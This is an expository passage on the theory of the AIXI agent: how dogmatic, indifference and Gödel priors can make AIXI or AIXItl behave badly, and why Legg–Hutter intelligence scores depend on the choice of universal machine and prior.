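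The result is stronger if the agent has a finite lifetime, meaning that the discount is zero after some step m. Then for any deterministic policy, there is a universal prior under which the policy's actions are the only optimal ones for the agent's entire life. Leike and Hutter title this corollary "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI". It holds even for incomputable policies, because a program can store a finite table of everything the policy would do in its first m steps.

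This prior needs no infinitesimal weights, unlike the priors in the theorem of Duanmu and colleagues. Under it, any policy that departs from the chosen one after a reachable history does worse.

A prior that makes one action uniquely optimal at each step can't make AIXI follow a policy that randomises, such as the coin toss that earned half the maximum in both the heaven and hell environments.

### Prediction, bandits and loops

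AIXI's failures would matter less if they occurred only in strange environments, so Leike and Hutter asked whether it succeeds at simpler tasks, such as predicting a sequence or playing a bandit. They found that one can't guarantee success even on these without further assumptions about the prior.

For example, an agent might have to predict the next bit of a sequence, receiving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. If the sequence is all 1s and the policy π repeats the predictions 0, 0, 1, then π is right one time in three. With γ = 0.9, its value varies between about 0.30 and 0.37, depending on how soon the next correct prediction comes. A dogmatic prior for π can make AIXI follow this pattern forever and do worse than guessing by coin toss.

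For this to work from the first step, ε must be below all of ξ's forecasts along the way. Such an ε exists because the forecasts cannot come arbitrarily close to zero. They are positive at every step, and on-policy convergence brings them close to π's true value, which is never below about 0.30.

Solomonoff's predictor, using the standard prior on any universal machine, would make only finitely many errors on this sequence. AIXI makes infinitely many, even though it receives enough information to do better. In a binary prediction task, a reward of 0 for predicting 0 implies that the right answer was 1. But AIXI's input does not specify that it is in a prediction task. In δ, predicting 1 at the wrong moment leads to hell, and AIXI's history so far is consistent with that.

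However, AIXI does learn to predict the sequence if it looks only one step ahead, choosing each action only for the next reward. Hutter proved this in his 2005 book. Leike and Hutter explain that such an agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

In the proof, when π is about to predict 0 yet again, ξ assigns almost no expected reward to that prediction. An agent that cares about later rewards would still lose something by deviating from π, because π will be right again within two steps, but an agent that looks only one step ahead would lose almost nothing. Its expected reward for predicting 0 keeps shrinking towards zero, while its expected reward for predicting 1 does not, since ξ always keeps some weight on the true environment. Eventually the expected reward for predicting 1 is higher even after multiplication by ε/(1 + ε). AIXI then predicts 1 and receives a reward,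 which refutes δ. With any fixed γ above 0, a designer could prevent this by choosing a small enough ε.

AIXI would still choose the left arm of the bandit if it looked only one step ahead. The left arm gives a reward of 0.2 at every pull, and in δ the punishment begins with the pull that departs from π. The expected next reward is therefore 0.2 on the left and at most 0.09 on the right. A dogmatic prior can thus hold AIXI to any arm with a positive average reward.

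The same applies when π is a loop. Suppose an agent moves between three adjoining rooms. It gets a reward of 0.4 for entering the first room, nothing for entering the second, and 1 for every step it spends in the third. If π goes back and forth between the first two rooms, its value is between 0.19 and 0.21 with γ = 0.9. A dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 can keep AIXI following π without ever entering the third room. This can happen even though the environment is very simple, since the agent sees which room it is in and can always return.

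### Other Bayesian agents

The 2015 proof relies on ξ being an environment in the class. Leike's thesis gives a version that doesn't need this. It pairs every environment ν with a modified copy that behaves like ν while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The new prior multiplies all the old weights by ε, then adds 1 − ε times ν's old weight to the weight of its copy.

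With ε = 0.1, each twin thus gains nine times the weight its original keeps. As long as the agent follows the policy, any observation that lowers an environment's weight lowers its twin's by the same factor, so the twins' total weight stays at 1 − ε. Departing from the policy therefore has a value of at most ε, and the rest of the proof is as before.

This version applies to any agent that maximises value in a mixture of environments, provided that its class contains the twins. A class of only bandits does not contain them, because pulling one arm of a bandit never changes the rewards from the others. An agent that knew it was playing a bandit could be too pessimistic about an arm, but it could not expect that pulling it would ruin the rewards from the other arms. AIXI can expect an action to ruin all later rewards because its class includes every computable environment.

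### Two dogmatic agents in a game

Leike also used dogmatic priors to show what can go wrong when several agents learn at once. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in every round. The first player gets a reward of 1 if the choices match, and the second gets it if they differ. In the only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy, both players choose at random with equal odds.

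Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The first player wins two rounds in three and the second wins the other. Both earn enough for dogmatic priors to keep them following these policies forever. Yet the first player could win every round by always choosing heads, and the second could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither ever switches, so play does not approach the equilibrium.

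This is consistent with a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. They showed that Bayesian players in a repeated game eventually play almost as well as they can against each other, if they know which game they are playing and each player's prior gives some weight to what the others actually do. Leike's players give each other's behavior some weight, because he constructed a class of environments large enough to include other Bayesian agents. But they don't know which game they are playing, so each can believe that an unfamiliar move would end the game and send it to hell.

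## Can a prior make AIXI indifferent, or stop its computable version from acting?

A dogmatic prior makes one action better than all the others at each step. Leike and Hutter also constructed the indifference prior, a universal prior that makes all actions equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps.

### Scrambling the actions

The construction changes the universal machine. Suppose a universal machine U receives the agent's actions as input and runs a program chosen by coin flips. The probability that U prints a given sequence of observations and rewards defines a universal mixture ξ. This is equivalent to weighting environments by 2^(−K), although the exact weights may differ.

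Let the agent have two actions, 0 and 1. The altered machine U′ first reads m extra bits, one for each step of the agent's life, and then an ordinary program for U. At each step, U′ passes the agent's action to the program unchanged if that step's extra bit is 0, and passes the other action if it is 1.

Take an agent that lives for a single step, and suppose that action 0 has value 0.9 under ξ and action 1 has value 0.1. The extra bit is a coin flip, so U′ swaps the actions half the time. In the new mixture ξ′ the values are

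action 0: ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.5,

action 1: ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.5.

The same thing happens over a longer life. If m = 2 and the agent takes action 0 and then action 1, the four possible pairs of extra bits turn this sequence into 01, 00, 11 and 10. These are all the sequences of two actions, each occurring once. Any other choice of actions gives the same four sequences in a different order. In general, write ξ(e | a) for the probability of the observations and rewards e when the agent takes the actions a. Then

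ξ′(e | a) = 2^(−m) · Σ ξ(e | b),

where the sum runs over all 2^m action sequences b. The agent's own actions a do not appear on the right-hand side, so nothing it does in its first m steps changes the probability of any reward in those steps. Later rewards carry no weight. Every policy therefore has the same value in ξ′, and every policy is optimal. Their common value is the value that tossing a fair coin at every step would have in the original mixture.

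With more than two actions, U′ shifts the actions around a circle instead of swapping them. If three actions have values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 under ξ, each has value 0.4 after a random shift.

The new prior is still universal. A program that starts with m zeros leaves every action unchanged, so each environment keeps at least 2^(−m) of its old weight. For m = 10, that is 1/1024.

### Evidence that AIXI can't use

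In the earlier bandit example, the left arm always gives a reward of 0.2 and the right arm always gives 1. Let m = 100, and suppose the agent has pulled each arm 25 times in an irregular order. With the indifference prior, AIXI still expects a reward of about 0.6 from either arm on the next pull, even though the same history would be overwhelming evidence for the right arm under an ordinary prior.

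The 50 rewards contain information about the first 50 extra bits, but each bit applies to only one step, and the 51st is still as likely to be 1 as 0. If a single bit governed all the steps, AIXI could infer it early and then choose the better arm.

Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI never takes the action that would disprove its pessimistic belief, but here it can try every arm and still have no reason to prefer one. After pulling only the right arm 50 times, for example, it would expect a reward close to 1 from the left arm as well.

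AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties, which its definition does not specify. It earns 0.2 at every step if it breaks ties in favour of the left arm, and 1 if it favours the right arm.

### The machine has to fit the lifetime

The designer must know the agent's lifetime m in advance. If the agent lives for 200 steps but U′ scrambles only the first 100 actions, those 100 still make no difference. From step 101, the agent's actions reach the program unchanged, so AIXI can prefer one to another.

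A discount that never reaches zero has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon for ε = 0.01 is 44 steps. Setting m = 44 therefore puts the initial values of all policies in ξ′ within 0.01 of each other. But these values need not be equal, so AIXI still has preferences about what to do from step 45 onwards.

Every program for U′ is longer than m bits, which is one reason Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural. For a lifetime of 100 steps, every description of an environment is longer than 100 bits. They point out that such a machine also causes problems for prediction. If a sequence's shortest program is longer than 100 bits, the bound of K errors allows Solomonoff's predictor to get its first 100 predictions all wrong.

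### One prior for all policies, or one for each

The indifference prior is a single prior under which all policies are optimal, whereas the finite-lifetime corollary of the dogmatic prior needs a different prior for each policy.

In the bandit, always pulling left, always pulling right and tossing a coin are all optimal under the indifference prior. A designer who wants a particular behaviour therefore needs a dogmatic prior or control over how AIXI breaks ties.

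It does cover policies that randomise, which a dogmatic prior cannot enforce, although AIXI has no particular reason to use them.

### AIXItl

Since no computer can run AIXI, Hutter's first report on it, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, included a computable version, AIXItl, based on what he called a "best vote". AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits and limits each to computing time t per step. It runs all the eligible programs and takes the action output by the one with the highest reward estimate.

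In AIXItl, each program must output an action and a claimed value for its own policy from then on at every step. If three programs output values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, AIXItl takes the second program's action. At the next step it compares the new values and may switch to a different program, so each program must be able to continue from a history that other programs' actions produced.

A useless program could be selected at every step by always reporting a value of 1. To prevent this, Hutter admits a program only if there is a proof that, at every step and after every history, the value it reports is at most the true value of its policy in the mixture ξ. He calls such a program a valid approximation.

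Before its first action, AIXItl checks whether each string of a fixed length is a proof, in a chosen formal system, that a particular program is valid. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are at most l bits long. If one of these programs later exceeds its time limit at some step, AIXItl sets that program's claim to 0 for that step.

On an ordinary machine, some programs do pass. Hutter's example is a program that approximates the best achievable value in ξ from below, stops after a fixed number of computing steps, and outputs the estimate it has reached as its claimed value. The estimates only rise towards the true value, so stopping early cannot make the claim too high. With enough computing steps, such programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's value after any given history.

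Hutter proved that AIXItl's claim at every step is at least as high as that of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. But AIXItl needs an enormous amount of computation to achieve this. With l = 100, it may have to run about 10^30 programs at each step. If proofs are 1,000 bits long, it also has to check about 10^301 strings before it takes its first action.

The guarantee also concerns only what programs can justify, so AIXItl would pass over a program that acts very well but can't support a high claim within its time limit. Hutter also acknowledged that some programs might be valid even though no proof of their validity exists. Leike found a machine on which this is true of every program.

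### The Gödel prior

The construction uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) recounts how Gödel encoded statements and proofs as numbers, which let Peano arithmetic express facts about its own proofs.

Let q be a program that lists all the consequences of Peano arithmetic one by one and halts if it finds a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q runs forever. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that q runs forever, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

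Leike uses q to define a new universal machine U′. At step k, U′ runs q for k steps. If q has halted by then, U′ outputs a claimed value of 2, whatever program it was given. Otherwise, it does what the original machine U would do.

No value can be above 1, and Peano arithmetic can prove this. It can therefore also prove that

if q halts, then no program is valid.

This is equivalent to saying that if some program is valid, q never halts. A proof that any program is valid would therefore give a proof that q never halts. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that q never halts, so it cannot prove that any program is valid. AIXItl's list of approved programs therefore stays empty, and it has no action to take.

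Raising the limits on time, program length or proof length does not help, because the proofs AIXItl searches for do not exist. Even a program whose value estimate is always 0 cannot be proved valid. It is valid, but on U′ a proof would have to rule out the case in which q halts and the machine replaces the 0 with a 2.

Peano arithmetic can prove that U and U′ behave identically at any single step. For step 1,000, the proof only has to follow q through its first 1,000 steps and show that it has not halted. The difficulty is proving this for all steps at once, which AIXItl requires before it starts. An agent that required only a proof of the current claim could get further, although the obvious proof would get longer with every step.

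Leike notes that the same construction works for any formal system that cannot prove its own consistency. Someone who knew that U′ contained a search for contradictions in Peano arithmetic could switch to a stronger system that proves Peano arithmetic consistent, such as standard set theory. A designer could then make q search for contradictions in set theory instead. Switching to an inconsistent system would not help, since it would prove every program valid, including the one that always claims a value of 1.

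### Why AIXI is unaffected

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then q never halts, and U and U′ give the same output for every input. Every program also has the same length on both machines, so the universal mixture and the value of every policy are the same. AIXI is defined by these values and doesn't need to prove anything about them, so it takes the same actions with either machine.

The name "Gödel prior" is therefore slightly misleading. Unlike the indifference and dogmatic priors, this one changes only how the machine is written and leaves the environments' weights unchanged. The change affects AIXItl because AIXItl relies on formal proofs about its programs.

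AIXItl is also vulnerable to the dogmatic and indifference priors, because it rates programs by their value in the mixture ξ. Under either prior, the values it proves will be correct for a bad mixture. Leike describes the formal system as "another point of failure" in addition to the choice of machine.

### Computable versions without proofs

A computable agent can approximate AIXI despite incompleteness. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that a program can do this without searching for proofs if it only needs an action whose value is within some small ε of the best. The program produces a series of guesses at the next action, and the guesses eventually settle on one that is good enough. Stopping the program after a fixed time gives a computable agent that approaches this standard as the time limit grows.

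The allowance of ε is there because two actions can have exactly the same value. Improving estimates may then keep changing which one appears better, so the guesses may never settle. Either choice is harmless, but no program can detect every tie. Partly for this reason, no program's guesses are certain to settle on exact AIXI's actions, as Leike and Hutter proved.

Leike considers AIXItl "needlessly complicated" given this simpler alternative. That seems right if the aim is to approximate AIXI. But Hutter had pointed out that approximations like the simpler one converge extremely slowly, and that one can never be sure they have reached the right answer. AIXItl does have a proof that its claims are not too high, on machines where such proofs exist.

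Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, describes environments in programming languages in which every program is certain to finish, so the agent needs no time limit. It also needs no limit on program length, because it calculates values digit by digit, to whatever precision a comparison requires. An exact tie would still make a comparison run forever, so Katayama chooses the last digits of each environment's prior weight at random, which makes the probability of a tie zero.

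This makes the agent computable but does not improve its prior. Katayama's result that values are computable to any precision holds for any prior, including bad ones. If a bad prior scrambled the agent's actions as the indifference prior does, the random last digits would determine what the agent did.

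## By whose prior is AIXI the most intelligent agent?

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior looks foolish, but no policy has a higher value under that prior, so calling it foolish requires a different measure. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known one, now called Legg–Hutter intelligence, which gives any agent a score.

They collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and computer scientists and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula, the intelligence of a policy π is

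Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments. Legg and Hutter used the weights 2^(−K(ν)), while Leike and Hutter allow any universal prior.

Suppose there are only three environments, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Policy A has values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in them, and policy B has values 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. Then A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.62. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, A would score 0.75 and B 0.49.

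Some choice of weights is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight and a finite total. Legg and Hutter justified theirs by Ockham's razor, which they regard as part of intelligence. For example, an IQ test may ask how the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues. The expected answer is 10, which follows from the simple rule of adding 2, although a polynomial of degree four also fits these numbers and gives 58.

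Legg and Hutter also gave an example in which the intelligent choice is fatal. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to answer "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A dim player who says "No" survives by luck. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions one would expect to succeed, given good prior assumptions about the world. Which player counts as intelligent therefore depends on those assumptions. Under a prior that gives high weight to this deadly game, it is the one who says "No" to the thirteenth note.

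### One property under three names

The sum that defines Υ(π) is π's value in the universal mixture ξ before any action. A policy therefore has maximal intelligence exactly when it is optimal in ξ at the start.

Balanced Pareto optimality, the version of Pareto optimality that allows trade-offs between environments, is the same property again. A policy π is balanced Pareto optimal if, for every other policy σ,

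Σ w(ν) · (V(π, ν) − V(σ, ν)) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side equals Υ(π) − Υ(σ), so the condition means that no policy scores higher than π. In the example with three environments, B gets 0.5 less than A in the first and 0.6 and 0.8 more in the other two. With the original weights, B's score is higher than A's by −0.25 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.09.

AIXI maximises value in ξ, so by construction it has the highest score on any scale that uses its own prior. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations.

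A policy can get the top score without matching AIXI after every history. AIXI acts optimally even after histories that its own earlier actions rule out, but the score doesn't depend on what a policy would do after those. For example, if AIXI starts with action a, a policy that copies it gets the same score even if it would act absurdly after starting with b.

No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class includes one environment that is heaven from the start and another that is hell from the start. If each has weight 0.05, all scores lie between 0.05 and 0.95. A policy that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score, and Leike and Hutter call this policy "AIXI's twin sister". Scoring that low is as hard as scoring high, since replacing every reward r by 1 − r turns one task into the other.

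### Scores that a program can reach

AIXI is incomputable, but a program can come arbitrarily close to its score. The program only needs a table of what AIXI would do during the effective horizon, after which it can repeat any action forever. With γ = 0.9, a table for 44 steps brings the score within 0.01 of AIXI's. No program can compute the entries in general, but the table is finite, so some program contains it. The same argument applies to any other policy, including AIXI's twin sister. Leike and Hutter conclude that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to any score that a policy achieves.

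A long enough table can therefore imitate all the learning that a high score requires. Legg and Hutter would not see this as a defect, since they judge an agent only by its behaviour.

The achievable scores can have large gaps between them if policies don't randomise. Let ν be an environment in which starting with action a leads to heaven and starting with b leads to hell, and let the scale use the mixture

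0.999 · ν + 0.001 · ξ.

Every deterministic policy scores either more than 0.999, if it starts with a, or less than 0.001, if it starts with b. Its later behaviour, including everything it might learn, affects its score by less than 0.001.

A policy that tosses a coin to choose its first action scores about 0.5. More generally, Leike points out that a policy can reach any score between the lowest and the highest by following AIXI with a suitable probability and the lowest-scoring policy otherwise.

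### Rigging the agent or the scale

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can score extremely badly when its prior differs from the one used to define the intelligence scale. This can result from a bad choice of either prior while the other is held fixed.

One way to make AIXI score badly is to keep the intelligence scale fixed and change AIXI's prior. Suppose scores on some ordinary scale range from 0.2 to 0.8. Some computable policy scores below 0.21, because computable policies can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate this policy so closely that its value is within 0.01 of the policy's value in every environment. Each score is a weighted average of these values, so the scores also differ by less than 0.01, and AIXI scores below 0.22. The same argument works for any margin above the minimum. Leike and Hutter named this corollary "Some AIXIs are Stupid".

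The other is to keep AIXI and change the scale. Let a be AIXI's first action, and let ν be an environment in which starting with a leads to hell and starting with anything else leads to heaven. Now use the mixture

ξ′ = (1 − ε) · ν + ε · ξ

for the scale. AIXI gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it scores at most ε. Any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and a policy that takes some other action forever scores at least 0.99.

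This proof relies only on AIXI's first action. The same construction works against any policy that always takes the same first action, so AIXI is no more vulnerable to it than other agents. But AIXI was supposed to be the most intelligent agent, and almost any other agent scores higher on this measure.

A third corollary is that for any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a scale on which π scores within ε of the maximum. One such scale comes from the dogmatic prior under which AIXI imitates π. AIXI with that prior gets the maximum score on this scale, and π scores within ε of it. Leike and Hutter remark that even "do nothing" is, within this small margin, the most intelligent policy on some scale.

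A score close to the maximum means little by itself. If a prior gives 99 per cent of its weight to heaven, every policy scores above 0.99, but the order of the policies stays the same. The dogmatic prior, by contrast, lowers the scores of rival policies. If doing nothing scores 0.3 on the original scale, it still scores 0.3 after the dogmatic weights are rescaled to total 1, but a policy that begins by doing something scores almost 0. The highest possible score on the new scale is only about 0.3.

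Whenever two deterministic policies differ in value in some environment, one universal prior ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. The buddy environments from the proof about Pareto optimality show why. If two such policies, π and σ, first act differently at step 3, after a history that both can reach, then with γ = 0.9, π does better than σ by 0.81 in π's buddy environment. A universal prior that gives this environment 90 per cent of the weight and the original mixture 10 per cent puts π ahead by at least 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.1, or about 0.63. Using σ's buddy instead gives σ the same lead. If the policies split later, the lead is smaller and the buddy needs more weight, but the method works as long as some discount weight remains.

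### Hibbard's one-bit environment

One might suspect that these scales work only because Leike and Hutter allow any positive weights, whereas the original definition requires weights of 2^(−K). Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already shown that the recipe offers no protection. For any environment μ and any small ε, he constructed a universal machine on which every policy satisfies

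V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε.

On this machine, the one-bit program "1" produces μ. A program for any other environment must start with a long string of zeros, followed by a program for some ordinary universal machine. With eleven zeros, all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2048. μ has a weight of ½, the most that the recipe can give any environment, since a program needs at least one bit. The order of the policies depends only on relative weights, and μ outweighs all the others combined by at least 1,000 to 1.

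Legg and Hutter compared IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with a simple learner that records which actions have brought reward after each observation. They ranked the learner higher because Deep Blue can only play chess, which has a small weight. If Deep Blue has value 0.9 at chess and the learner 0.1, then on Hibbard's machine with chess as μ and ε = 0.001, Deep Blue scores at least 0.45 and the learner less than 0.051.

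Hibbard also anticipated that an intelligence measure could be rigged against AIXI through the choice of universal machine. He imagined an environment containing a table of AIXI's possible behaviour during its first n steps. In each of those steps, the environment gives AIXI a reward of 0 and a chosen rival a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and n = 44, AIXI's value in this environment is at most 0.01 and the rival's is at least 0.99. On a machine that gives this environment a one-bit program, AIXI scores less than 0.006 and the rival more than 0.49. Leike and Hutter's later version requires knowing only one of AIXI's actions, because that action leads immediately to hell, where the reward is always 0.

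Hibbard also examined finite sets of environments that have the same number of internal states and never return to an earlier state. If all environments in such a set have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards (0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1). Whatever has happened before, rewards of 0 and 1 are equally common across these environments in each new state, so experience doesn't help an agent. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem for search. A score can reward learning only if it gives more weight to environments whose past helps predict their future, and Hibbard concluded that the machine used to define the score must be chosen carefully.

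### A flaw or a feature?

In a list of the score's merits, Legg and Hutter wrote that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. In the same list, they called the score "objective" and free of subjective criteria. They took some comfort from the invariance theorem, by which changing the machine alters every weight by at most a constant factor.

That factor can be large. If the translators between two machines are 10 bits long, an agent that scores 0.9 on one machine is guaranteed only about 0.0009 on the other. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple. The results of 2008 and 2015 don't refute this, since they use contrived machines and priors, but they show that some restriction is needed.

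Leike and Hutter call the score "highly subjective". Balanced Pareto optimality and optimality in the mixture are equally subjective, because both are equivalent to maximizing the score. One can still call AIXI the most intelligent agent, but only relative to its own prior.

Some critics object to the weights even on an ordinary machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Ockham's razor. Hibbard suggested that short programs make better explanations of an agent's observations, but that the score uses programs as questions. Longer programs tend to be harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. He added that the weights must still eventually shrink towards zero, because there are infinitely many of them and their total is finite.

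Legg and Hutter's partial reply was that a complex environment need not be difficult, since one with an intricate structure may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They weight environments by complexity to reward agents, on average, for preferring simple hypotheses. This explains why one might choose such weights, but it doesn't determine which machine to measure simplicity on.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that the dependence on the choice of machine could be an advantage. There may be many kinds of intelligence, and different machines could measure different kinds. For example, a machine on which chess-related environments have short programs could measure chess intelligence. Hibbard's construction would then be useful.

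Letting every universal machine define its own kind of intelligence is a reasonable way to use the formula, but it gives up the single scale on which Legg and Hutter wanted to compare any two agents. "AIXI is the most intelligent agent" becomes a statement about a family of agents, each of which is best at its own kind of intelligence. One of these kinds consists in doing nothing, and another in not starting with AIXI's first action. Anyone who refuses to call these intelligence needs a reason to exclude the machines that define them, and the formula does not provide one.

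Alexander and Hutter also question whether a very low score is a sign of stupidity. Someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test must know the right answers. If rewards can be negative and the machine treats rewards and punishments symmetrically, the distance of an agent's score from zero could measure its skill at steering rewards in either direction. By that measure, a dogmatic AIXI that imitates its twin sister is highly intelligent. But a different dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate a policy that ignores its rewards, such as repeating one action, and such policies score zero on a symmetric machine.

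### Letting environments vote

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, had earlier tried to compare agents without numerical weights. He objected that such weights depend on the choice of machine and let simple environments dominate the score. He noted that almost all environments need descriptions of more than 100 bits, but the few with shorter descriptions determine nearly the whole score.

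Alexander proposes comparing two agents by a vote over an infinite list of environments. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more total reward in it, or for a tie. He ignores margins because every environment has a copy whose rewards are 10,000 times as large, so he argues that the size of a margin carries little information. His proposal covers only deterministic agents and environments.

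Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to such a vote when there are finitely many voters and at least three options. Any rule that respects unanimity, and that ranks two options only by how the voters rank those two, must then always follow one particular voter. Here the voters are environments, so a single environment would decide which agent is more intelligent. Alexander proved that this would be a poor test, because another agent can match whatever reward an agent gets in one environment by following a memorised list of actions and ignoring everything it observes.

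Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that rules without a dictator exist when there are infinitely many voters. Such a rule corresponds to an ultrafilter, which specifies the sets of voters that win elections. The empty set never wins, and adding voters to a winning set leaves it winning. The voters common to any two winning sets also form a winning set. For any set of voters, either that set or the set of all the others wins. An ultrafilter is free if no voter can win alone.

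Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments in which A earns more reward form a winning set. This ranking is always consistent. If A beats B and B beats C, the environments in both winning sets also form a winning set, and A earns more than C in all of them. Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments is a winning set, so Hibbard's trick of letting one environment dominate no longer works.

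But someone has to choose the ultrafilter. Suppose A earns more in every even-numbered environment and B earns more in every odd-numbered one. The ultrafilter must treat either the even or the odd environments as decisive, and the rules don't determine which. Suppose also that the first observation reveals whether the environment is even or odd, and a third agent copies A in the even ones and B in the odd ones. It never does worse than A or B and does better than each of them in half the environments. Yet if the even environments are decisive, this agent is rated exactly as intelligent as A.

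A variation on the buddy environments shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of free ultrafilter. Let the list contain all computable deterministic environments, and suppose A and B act differently after some history that both can reach. Infinitely many environments reproduce this history and then reward only A's action, since they can differ in the observations they produce later. Infinitely many others reward only B's action. Any infinite set of environments can decide the ranking under some free ultrafilter, so A ranks higher under one free ultrafilter and B under another, just as with universal priors.

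Alexander accepts that different lists and ultrafilters can produce different rankings, and he thinks this is fitting because intelligence comes in different types. He describes the ultrafilter as a "master-parameter" that contains many complicated choices. An ultrafilter is also harder to examine than a universal machine. One can write down a universal machine and study which environments it gives more weight, but no one can exhibit a free ultrafilter, even though mathematicians can prove that they exist.

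### The score as a continuum

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still base their account of machine intelligence on the score. They use "AGI" for a system roughly as capable as a median human at most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. They place both on a continuum of Legg–Hutter intelligence, with AIXI at its upper end by definition. They say their use of the score is "not literal" and is meant to give these informal notions some formal grounding.

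They address the objection only in part. They acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that should be useful in ours. They suggest that one could restrict the tasks to those of human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A less strict option is to use a different universal machine, or in practice to train a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, which amounts to learning a prior. They do not mention the dogmatic prior or the scales on which AIXI scores close to zero when they discuss the theory's shortcomings.

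This omission affects one of their claims. They write that as a set of test tasks becomes broader and approaches the full Legg–Hutter score, AIXI is guaranteed to outperform more specialised algorithms eventually. This guarantee holds only if the weights of the tasks also approach those of AIXI's own prior. The scale on which AIXI scores at most 0.01 covers every computable environment, but its weights come from a different prior.

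Their comparison between AGI and ASI is less vulnerable to this problem because it rests on human tasks rather than on the choice of a machine. Suppose one system beats another by at least 0.2 in environments that carry 90 per cent of the weight. Even if it loses by the maximum of 1 in all the others, it still leads overall by at least 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08. Everyone whose prior gives those environments that much weight will agree on the ranking, even if they weight the other environments differently.

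## Would a natural choice of universal machine rule out bad priors?

Ruling out the bad priors on principle requires a test of naturalness that the machines behind them fail. These machines were designed to mislead AIXI. Leike and Hutter call the ones that produce the indifference and dogmatic priors unnatural, and suggest that their results can guide the search for a better machine.

### Compiler size

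One candidate test measures how easily machines can imitate each other. It uses compiler size, the length in bits of the shortest program that lets one machine run another's programs.

Müller's idea in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* is that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He gives an example in which imitation is far harder in one direction than the other. A string s records the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, the shortest program for s is almost certainly about a million bits long. A rigged machine prints s when it reads a 0, and runs an ordinary program when it reads a 1 followed by that program. The rigged machine can therefore imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine can imitate the rigged one only with a compiler that contains s, which takes about a million bits.

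Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the compiler sizes for their bad machines. In these bounds, U is the good machine, K is the length of the shortest description on U, m is the agent's lifetime, and π and ε are the policy and threshold of the dogmatic prior.

| Bad machine | Extra bits to run it on U | Extra bits to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
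| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

For a lifetime of 100 steps, running U on the indifference machine costs 100 bits. Running U on the dogmatic machine costs 4 bits if ε = 0.1, 7 bits if ε = 0.01, and 20 bits if ε is one in a million. (Strictly, the weight ε/2 in the construction calls for one bit more.)

These few bits have a large effect because each extra bit halves ε. In the earlier example with Laplace's rule of succession, halving ε roughly doubles the number of consecutive zero rewards needed to end the guarantee that AIXI follows π.

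U needs a long program to simulate the dogmatic machine only if π or ε is hard to describe. "Always pull the left arm" is a short policy, so U can simulate its dogmatic machine with a short program, and that machine can also simulate other machines easily. Müller's rigged machine fails the test because it contains a million random bits, but a dogmatic machine for a simple policy has no such random bits.

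Hutter suggested in his 2005 book that the chosen machine should have a short compiler on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter consider adding the reverse requirement, that the reference machine should also have a short compiler on the chosen machine. Together, the two requirements limit the bias by excluding dogmatic priors for complicated policies, very small values of ε, and indifference priors for long lifetimes.

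But someone still has to choose the reference machine. Every machine can run its own programs without a compiler, so every machine passes the test when it is its own reference. If the reference machine is dogmatic about pulling the left arm, other machines with the same bias do better on the test. Leike and Hutter conclude that the demand "just pushes the choice of the UTM to the reference machine".

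### How much agreement between priors is worth

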